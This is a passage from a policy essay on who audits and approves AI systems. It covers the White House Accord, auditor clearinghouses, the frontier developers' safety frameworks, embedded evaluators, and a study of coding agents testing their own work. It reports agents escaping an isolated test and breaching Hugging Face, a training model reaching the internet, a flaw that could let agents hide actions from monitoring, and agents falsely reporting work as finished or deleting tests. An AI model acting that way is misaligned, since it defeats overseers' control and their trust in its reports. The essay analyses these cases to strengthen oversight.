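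The 2025 version of AB 1405 was more modest. It would have required AI auditors to register with the state, given the public a way to report misconduct, and restricted auditors from going to work for a company soon after auditing it. The company would still have chosen its auditor, and the bill attached no particular consequence to a bad finding. Registration would at least have created a record of who the auditors are, which a state would need if it later wanted to assign them at random.

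### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's four layers of "controls and audits". Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that those controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator then does the same. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

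The company appoints the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't provide for a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to develop the standards themselves. A bad finding goes to the board committee. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the finding, report it to the government or stop using the model during repairs.

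The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor has to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a company with a weak monitor that works as designed could pass. An auditor might well point out the weakness, but the accord doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents the free choice of auditor as an advantage because government licensing can be slow and can protect established firms from competitors. Cato also argues that an audit trail would help courts tell recklessness from an honest accident, and that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break public promises. Both points have some merit, but the commission can enforce only what a company promised, and a company can keep a promise to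 be audited by hiring a friendly auditor.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* finds the safeguards sensible but objects that nothing compels companies to adopt them. The signatories did say in the accord that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The administration's AI task force has since met the companies and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A deadline makes it harder for a company to put off hiring an auditor, but it may also favour whichever auditor can start soonest and asks for least.

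Some auditors want stricter rules too. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues that a credible market also protects those who do the work properly from competitors who don't. Auditors benefit from rules that require audits, but the evidence from Gujarat supports the commentary's point on price. An audit firm there that took all the measurements could hardly compete with firms that charged less than the measurements cost.

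### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The day before the accord, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a proposal much closer to the Gujarat reform. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) asks for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. Developers that opt in would pay fees into the system, and the money would also help new audit firms start.

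The memo criticizes AI safety claims for relying "entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. That is slightly too strong, since the UK's AI Security Institute also tests models, but it is a fair description of most of the market.

The memo compares its plan with crash tests, drug approval and financial auditing. Financial auditing is an awkward example because public companies generally choose and pay their auditors, even though an independent board oversees the profession. Duflo and colleagues point out that the American reforms of 2002 added this oversight without changing the basic incentive, and that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Financial auditing is therefore a precedent for accreditation and oversight. Gujarat is a better precedent for assigning auditors, although it was only a two-year experiment.

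The plan's main weakness is that joining is voluntary. A developer that expects a bad report can decline to join, and one that dislikes its first auditor might leave. The fees would then come mostly from companies with little to hide. An agency could fix this for its own purchases by refusing to buy high-impact AI from developers outside the system. Another concern in the memo is that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. A clearinghouse under government oversight would face the same pressure, perhaps through the choice of which firms to accredit. Assigning auditors by lottery from the accredited list would limit the damage.

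Expertise may be the hardest constraint. NTIA found that demand for people who can carry out responsible AI practices substantially exceeds supply. If only five firms can assess language models competently and three have worked for the developer within the past two years, the clearinghouse draws from the remaining two, and the developer can guess which firm it will get. Irregular's work for four large developers suggests how concentrated such a market can be. Funding new firms would help eventually, but they would need several years to train people, and developers can usually pay those people more.

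The cost looks easier to justify. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. A $60,000 assessment of the fraud system would cost less than 1% of an $8 million order. The system wrongly delays about 6,000 payments a year, so if the assessment helped the agency prevent a quarter of those delays, it would cost $40 per delay prevented.

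### Certificates for an agent's autonomy

An assessor can also certify one limited property of a system, which may be more realistic than certifying that the whole system is safe. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose certificates for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by, for example, running code or editing files. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At level 4, the agent works alone but asks for approval when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. At level 5, the user can only watch and, if necessary, switch the agent off.

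A certificate would state the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and setting. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and a written case, with evidence, that it stays at or below that level. A third party would test the agent privately and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. If the developer changed the model or the tools, it would need to renew the certificate, perhaps by a faster route for minor updates.

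If the fraud system held such a certificate for level 4, an official would have some evidence that it requests approval before it stops a payment. Renewal after changes is also a good feature.

It is hard to show that an agent never exceeds its level. If the system asks for approval on all 300 of an assessor's test claims, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At 2,000 flags a month, that would mean about 20 payments stopped without approval. The integrator can largely avoid relying on the agent's behaviour by giving the agent no technical means of stopping a payment, which an assessor can verify more easily.

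The level is also a poor indicator of how much harm the system does. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent approval from becoming a meaningless rubber stamp, and Michigan's staff took part in thousands of fraud findings that turned out to be wrong. The proposal would allow government agencies, nonprofits or for-profit companies to issue certificates, but it doesn't settle who chooses and pays the third party. If developers could choose among several companies, they would have the same reason as the factories in Gujarat to prefer a lenient one.

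### Whether the assessor advises or decides

An assessor with the power to refuse can stop a dangerous system even when the official is under pressure to launch it. Some notified bodies in the EU have a similar power over regulated products. But a private firm that decides whether 500 delayed payments a month are tolerable is making a public choice, and claimants can't hold it to account. The firm may also start refusing any system that could embarrass it.

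CSET recommends dividing responsibility so that government keeps the final approval. This is better for contracted work, because knowing about testing gives an assessor no special authority on how long an honest claimant should wait. CSET would also create a centre of excellence to oversee the work and support assessments.

An official who signs off without being able to question the assessor's report isn't really deciding, so the agency should have at least one employee who can read the full report and rerun part of it. After an adverse finding, the agency could also delay the launch until the official has replied in writing, so that the assessor wouldn't need a veto to get an answer.

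CSET's division assumes that an official outside the company has a decision to make. A benefits agency buying a fraud-detection system has such an official, but when a developer releases a model to the public under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the developer's own board.

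## AI developers that approve their own systems

The senior official at the benefits agency decides whether the fraud system may run. Before the integrator could license the model inside that system, the model's developer had already decided it was safe enough to train and sell. The agency took no part in the developer's decision and can usually see only a published summary of the evidence.

The developer's decision also covers different harms. The large developers' policies deal mainly with catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A model that is far from being able to do that may still wrongly flag people who have moved house, so the agency can't rely on the developer's approval to rule out delayed payments. But the agency has no practical way to check the developer's judgment on catastrophic risks, and a mistake there affects every customer.

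### Who decides inside the company

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. Top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the outcome. The committee can delay a major release until the company resolves its safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

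OpenAI's more recent description, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, is vaguer. It requires a model to pass one safety review before employees use it for practical work and another before its public release, but OpenAI writes only that the advisory group and the board committee "may" be involved in these decisions. Their roles could change, because the company has been rewriting the framework since August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

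OpenAI's directors also have an unusual legal duty to consider only the company's mission, not its profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let the company restructure, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, and this duty is the most important of them. It addresses the directors' motives, but they still depend on the staff for the facts.

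Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Other employees criticise the draft, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders to comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed.

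The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic designed the trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in the company and would eventually choose most of the board. Both bodies must approve a report themselves if marginal risk, the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, plays a major role in the company's case. This requirement is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument very attractive. But the officer who approves the report also interprets the policy, which presumably includes deciding what counts as a "major role".

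Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 revision, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version named three councils, all inside Google, that could approve the company's response. Neither version provides for a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

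| Function | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing | Its research and engineering teams | Its research and engineering teams | Its research and engineering teams |
| Producing evidence | Its own staff, plus outside testers it chooses | Internal experts, who also draft the Risk Report, plus outside testers it chooses | Its own staff, plus outside testers it chooses |
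| Reviewing | Safety Advisory Group | Other employees, usually with some outside comment | Internal governance bodies |
| Accepting the risk | Top management | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if marginal risk is central | Internal governance bodies |
| Monitoring with power to stop | Staff who respond to alerts, and management; the board committee can delay a release | Staff who monitor the models, and management | Staff who monitor the models, and management |

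Most of the reviewers in this table have technical independence at best. They work for the company whose model they review, and many of them own part of it. Anthropic partly compensates by showing the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can report a breach of the policy anonymously. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. Misleading 200 well-informed colleagues is much harder than misleading two executives, although all 200 may share the assumptions behind the Risk Report.

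### Anthropic's rewritten pledge

These companies also write the rules that their internal approvers apply. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards required at each. In the changelog for its 2024 version, the company described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

The rewrite of February 2026 dropped that unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the second list alone, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons. Testing turned out to be more ambiguous than the company expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory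 trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest security measures without their help.

Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful developer pauses, the least careful ones could set the pace. Suppose five developers each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 4.9%. If one stops, the total falls to 3.9%. If it continues, and its research and example reduce the risk at all five firms to 0.75%, the total is about 3.7%, so continuing is safer. If its influence reduces the risk only to 0.9%, the total is 4.4%, so stopping is safer. The break-even point is a reduction of about a fifth in each firm's risk. But the developer that wants to continue is also the one estimating how much it would reduce its rivals' risk, and all five can make the same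 argument.

Critics of the change can point out that a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached. The company openly says it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and that the alternative was to define the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. Being open about the retreat is better than hiding it, but customers who relied on the earlier pledge still lost it without having any say.

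Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either condition holds. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases and that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026).

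An outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if the report covers a highly capable model and someone in Anthropic's leadership or trust judges that the public version is significantly redacted. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, calls the first condition "a very high bar". Roughly, a model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost or if automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress.

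Anthropic revised that threshold in April and again in July. Under the July text, if the overall pace of progress is steady, a model doesn't cross the threshold merely because progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasonably explains that it wants to detect a runaway acceleration, which is hard to define. Still, the company was adjusting the trigger for its own outside review. Other revisions gave the company less control over such reviews. Since April the trust has been able to request one at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

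### Laws that enforce a developer's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar duties from 1 January 2027. The developer chooses the thresholds, the safeguards and the people who decide. The state can act if the developer breaks its own framework, makes false statements about it or fails to report a serious incident, but neither law requires the developer to get permission to train or release a model.

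This approach is defensible because legislators would struggle to write good thresholds when Anthropic can't tell whether its own models have passed the ones it wrote. A published framework also gives employees and prosecutors something to compare with the company's conduct. The weakness is that the law makes ambitious promises risky, since a developer that promises an outside review before every release can be punished for skipping one, while a developer that promises only to consult its chief executive can easily comply.

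California also limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, which is very little compared with the revenue from a new model. Leaving aside damage to the developer's reputation, the fine would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million to the developer, even if the state caught every one.

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legal compliance document separate from their voluntary policy. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. It has its own sections on accepting systemic risk and on who is responsible for managing it. OpenAI described its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Separating the documents probably makes it easier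 to change a voluntary promise without changing the framework that the state can enforce.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The suit alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says it was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

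Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, a court would have power over OpenAI's testing that SB 53 gives no official. But the court would use that power long after the attack, and the allegations are still unproven.

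### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

A developer that approves its own systems can still refuse approval, even when refusing is expensive. OpenAI stopped or held back its own work at least three times between August and October 2026.

The first time, OpenAI clearly acted after the harm. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The company strengthened its safeguards during the pause and restarted the run on 28 August.

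The September pause came earlier in the chain of events. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Containment had already failed, but the reported consequence was small because the model had only queried an outside chatbot. Some press coverage linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, so the pause may also have been a late response to that probing.

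The best example of a developer deciding whether to approve its own system is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI was shelving the release, before any customer could use the model, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company had also placed the earlier GPT-6 Astra in its own highest category of cyber risk, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI still released that model, with restrictions. Several federal agencies, by contrast, removed the high-impact label from their systems.

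Outsiders can verify little of this. They can see that GPT-6.1 Astra isn't on sale, but they can't check whether OpenAI's employees use it or whether its test results were as bad as reported. A paused training run is even harder to confirm without access to the company's computers. These decisions are more believable because they cost OpenAI money, but they don't show how many other risky runs it approved, so outsiders can't work out how often it refuses approval.

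OpenAI also replayed the July attack through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the test.

The monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin. A developer that expects to fall behind will want to reduce that overhead, and an internal approving body would have to resist that pressure.

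### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with an employee's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for them. Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development. Testing the finished model also can't show whether the company monitors its agents properly.

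Several of these arrangements have begun or have agreed terms.

| Evaluator and developer | Size or length | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | The internal monitoring system |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risk, with employee-level access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice |
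| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Analysis of models during training, including debugging |

The July pilot is the only OpenAI pilot in this table with published results. METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Two people found these in three weeks, which suggests the internal reviewers had overlooked a lot. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

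The public received only a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. Customers therefore couldn't tell whether the summary left out the most worrying findings.

Anthropic has gone further than other AI developers in giving outside evaluators access to its systems. Abdullahi (2026) reported the arrangement on 16 October in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is right that six people will miss things, but they can choose where to look, and the developer doesn't know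 in advance which documents they will read.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Apollo can examine agreed claims about particular models and periods, and OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may talk to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

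That right makes a refusal visible, and a careful customer could learn a good deal from a sentence like "OpenAI declined to confirm this." Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the freedom to explain its limits as essential. OpenAI also agreed not to demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Goodfire's role is more awkward. Its researchers will help debug models, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This may well make the models safer, but Goodfire could end up assessing its own repairs.

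Evaluators' right to publish has been the hardest point to settle. Amodei had promised that they could publish key findings without editorial control. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information.

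An evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could carry that knowledge to a competitor, and the details that matter for judging risk are often valuable to competitors. But the developer decides which details are too valuable to publish. In an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers also approved what non-public information METR could disclose. A neutral third party could settle disputes over redactions without publishing the secrets.

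In all of these arrangements, evaluators can review but cannot approve or refuse anything. The developer chooses the evaluators, accepts the risk and decides whether to stop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions. A developer could give findings more influence by delaying its next training stage, as an agency would delay a launch, until it has answered an evaluator's objection in writing.

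### Safety cases as a condition of training

OpenAI now says it requires safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so uncertainty counts against proceeding, as it should have at NASA before Challenger. Requiring the company to renew the case during training also addresses the problem Apollo identifies with testing only the finished model.

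OpenAI wants other developers to accept a similar rule. Around the beginning of December, it proposed that leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The first test would be whether people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. A common rule would keep cautious companies from losing business to reckless ones, the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge.

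For now, OpenAI writes its own safety cases, reviews them and decides whether they are good enough. The Nimrod also had a safety case, which failed partly because nobody read it critically. Under the proposal, as RBC-Ukraine describes it, developers must demonstrate that their systems are safe, but no outsider is appointed to judge the result. Apollo and the other evaluators could examine parts of a safety case, but OpenAI has not agreed to stop training if they find it unconvincing.

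Unlike these evaluators, a large customer can refuse to buy. One benefits agency with an $8 million order is unlikely to change a developer's plans, but GSA has more bargaining power. It could require every developer it buys from to publish evaluators' unresolved objections and the developer's replies. GSA would still have no say in whether training continues, but the official at the benefits agency would know what risk the developer had accepted on everyone's behalf.

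## AI agents that test and report on their own work

The integrator in the fraud example licenses a model as a component of the system, but it may also use a model to build the system. A coding agent reads the specification, writes the program and its tests, fixes whatever fails and reports that the work is ready. If an employee glances at that report and forwards it to the agency, the agent has done the work, produced the evidence and, in practice, reviewed it. The integrator still signs the certificate, but perhaps nobody at the firm knows more about the system than what the agent included in its summary.

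Agents' summaries of their own work are often wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, about a third of them freelance or independent. About 41% of respondents said they often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

An agent has a reason to favour a passing result, even though it has no payment at stake. It keeps working until its tests pass, so the tests act as its reward, and anything that makes them pass ends the job. Sion and April cite experiments in which agents deleted tests or found ways around them. In their own study, the agent did neither, but its tests still left gaps.

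### The builder's tests against a separate verifier

Sion and April used three small Python services, each with ten plain-language requirements. They wrote the service for documents and payments themselves. Models from two other companies wrote the ones for room booking and equipment loans, so the 46 planted faults weren't all the researchers' own ideas. Each fault was a small edit that passed the basic tests given to the builder but failed a hidden set.

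The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote each service five times, along with its own tests. A verifier then wrote separate tests without seeing the builder's conversation or tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. Before the runs, the researchers registered their two main hypotheses, that this verifier would catch more faults than the builder's tests and that a verifier from another provider would perform differently.

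| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model in a fresh context, from the specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model in a fresh context, with the code in view | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model in a fresh context, both stages | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
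| Another provider's model, both stages | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The same-model verifier missed fewer than 5% of the faults when it used both stages, while the builder missed about 15%. The verifier did better on 11 faults and worse on one, with no difference on the other 34 (corrected p = 0.006). All of the gain came from two services. On equipment loans, the builder and the verifier caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

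The other provider's model, GPT-5.5, averaged no better as a verifier than the builder's own tests, even though a different company's model might be expected to have different blind spots. It did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester, and it used little more than half as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

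Other research gives reason to doubt that changing providers is enough. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models that found correlated errors even across providers, and another that found models' mistakes becoming more similar as the models improve. If two companies' models both approve the fraud system, the official therefore has less reassurance than two independent approvals would give. An agency that can insist on only one precaution should probably ask for a fresh context rather than a different provider.

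### A payment key tied to the wrong thing

One planted fault shows what the builder's tests missed. When a user's connection drops during a payment, their software retries the request with the same key, a label the server uses to recognize a repeat. The specification tied each key to the user, but the fault tied it to the session, a single period of being logged in.

Suppose a user pays $40, loses the connection, logs in again and retries with the same key. The correct program finds the key under her account and ignores the duplicate. The faulty program looks for the key in the new session, doesn't find it and charges her another $40. A test that pays and retries without logging out passes on both programs. To catch the fault, a test has to log in twice, send the same key each time and check that only one payment exists.

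The builder's program handled this correctly in every run, but the builder's tests never checked it. They also missed a similar fault in the markers that track a user's place in a long list. The two faults and five runs gave ten chances to catch a fault. The builder's tests caught none, and the verifier's caught six.

The gap in the tests does no harm at delivery, because the program is correct, but it matters when somebody changes the program. If an agent later tidies the login code and accidentally causes duplicate payments, the old tests will still pass. At a benefits agency, claimants who received two payments might then look like fraudsters.

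Working from the specification alone also led the verifier to raise at least one open question in about 91% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left some points vague, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. The verifier often raised this question, but the builder never did. For the fraud system, a similar verifier might ask what counts as a suspect claim before anyone builds the wrong thing. It won't catch every omission, though, because no version in the study asked whether an administrator could read all the documents.

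### Why the gate blocked correct programs

All 15 of the builder's programs were correct, so Sion and April could measure the verifier's false alarms but not how many bad releases it would have stopped. A release gate that relied on the same-model verifier's raw results would have blocked 14 of the 15 programs, while one that relied on the builder's own tests would have blocked none.

The researchers' own mistake explained 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had looked invalid. Their harness, the software that runs the tests, called every test without its inputs, so any test that needed inputs crashed on every program. When the researchers reran those tests properly, the gate still blocked eight of the 15 programs. The number fell to two when they also threw out tests that failed on a reference program known to be correct.

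Eight is the more realistic figure for an agency, because an agency has no reference program to show which tests are wrong. Fewer than 1% of the verifier's tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release. If a gate stops half of all good releases, people will soon override it routinely.

In one run, the builder helped expose the broken harness by replying that the verifier's tests were crashing because they had been called without their inputs. It left its program unchanged. This is a good reason to let an operator dispute a finding and to show the dispute to whoever decides on the release. Sion and April would give that person a report listing what the verifier confirmed, what it found broken and what it didn't check. They haven't yet tested whether such a report leads to better decisions.

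### Which grade a second call reaches

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes five grades of independence for checks on an agent's work.

| Grade | Koch's description | In the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | Self-check by the same agent in the same context | The building agent rereads its own program |
| I1 | Fresh context | A new session checks the program without the earlier conversation |
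| I2 | Separate verifier role, with protected requirements or test inputs | The integrator runs a testing agent whose tests the building agent can't edit |
| I3 | An authenticated party who can't change the product, the policy or the criteria | An agency reviewer has read-only access |
| I4 | A separate qualified person, team or organisation | An outside laboratory does the check |

A second call to the same model stays at I0 if it continues the same conversation and reaches I1 if it starts a new one. Sion and April's verifier was probably at I2, because it had its own role and the builder never saw its tests. Koch states that a different prompt or model is not enough for another AI call to reach I3 or I4.

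Reaching a higher level depends on who controls the verifier. If the integrator's staff can edit the verifier's instructions, or rerun it until it returns an approval, the check stays at I2 at best, whichever company made the model. If an agency employee runs the same model from the agency's account, with permission to read the program but not to change it or the criteria, the check arguably reaches I3. The employee would be the authenticated party, and the model would be a tool. Sion and April usefully add that the verifier's goal must not depend on the builder's success. A verifier fails this condition if the integrator has instructed it to get the release approved by Friday.

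Koch sets the minimum grade for each claim separately, which would save money. The agency might accept I1 for the layout of the integrator's monthly reports and demand I4 for the claim that the system can't stop a payment by itself. But the grades don't depend on who pays for the check. A laboratory that the integrator chose and hired could qualify for I4, and so could the auditors in Gujarat who wrote down false readings.

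### Waived and passed

Suppose the test for two claimants with the same name at the same address fails the day before launch. The official lets the system start anyway for one month, while staff handle those claims by hand. That may be a good decision, but Koch's rules require the result to be recorded as "waived", with a scope and an end date, and never as "pass". If an agent later condenses 400 test results into "all checks cleared", the next reviewer will reasonably assume that the system can tell the two claimants apart.

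Koch also separates a waiver from accepting residual risk, where the official accepts the consequences of a failure without treating the failed check as a success. Deferring a problem leaves the matter open and doesn't allow the work to proceed. In practice, a waiver can easily be mistaken for a deferral. A team that says "We'll fix it after launch" and then launches has waived the problem without recording the waiver.

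In Koch's scheme, evidence counts only for the exact version tested, and it can expire when something it depends on changes, including the model. The developer's June update would have made the fraud system's March results stale. Koch has published software that encodes such rules, but the scheme is one author's proposal and has not been tested in the field. Keeping every dependency up to date could take more work than a small contractor would accept.

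Tan followed a similar rule in an engineering example. An AI-generated design program for part of an aircraft wing passed all 23 of its fixed checks. The later stress figures also looked favourable, but there wasn't enough evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable answer, so Tan didn't count them as a pass and referred them to an engineer.

### When a developer's model rates the developer

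Developers also use their own models to produce figures that outsiders might use to judge risk. In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research its Claude models carry out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area where Claude works fully autonomously.

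The index matters because automated research could produce dangerous models faster than people can assess them. Anthropic's policy makes some outside reviews depend partly on whether AI is dramatically speeding up progress.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude judge rated their level of automation. In Koch's terms this is I1 or perhaps I2, since Anthropic controls the records, both models and the criteria.

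The judge could overestimate Claude's contribution if a researcher worked out the idea on a whiteboard and only the agent's part was written down, or underestimate it if nobody mentioned the agent. The boundary between "leads" and the level below it, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, is also blurry. More than 90% of the work is at that lower level or above, so a slightly more generous reading of "close direction" could change the 26% figure a lot. The rise since February is more believable than the figure itself, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way.

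Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Raj reports that the company also plans to have outside evaluators monitor key metrics. An outside evaluator could check the index at low cost by rating 200 randomly chosen tasks by hand. The result would be accurate to within about six percentage points, not counting errors caused by any gaps in the records.

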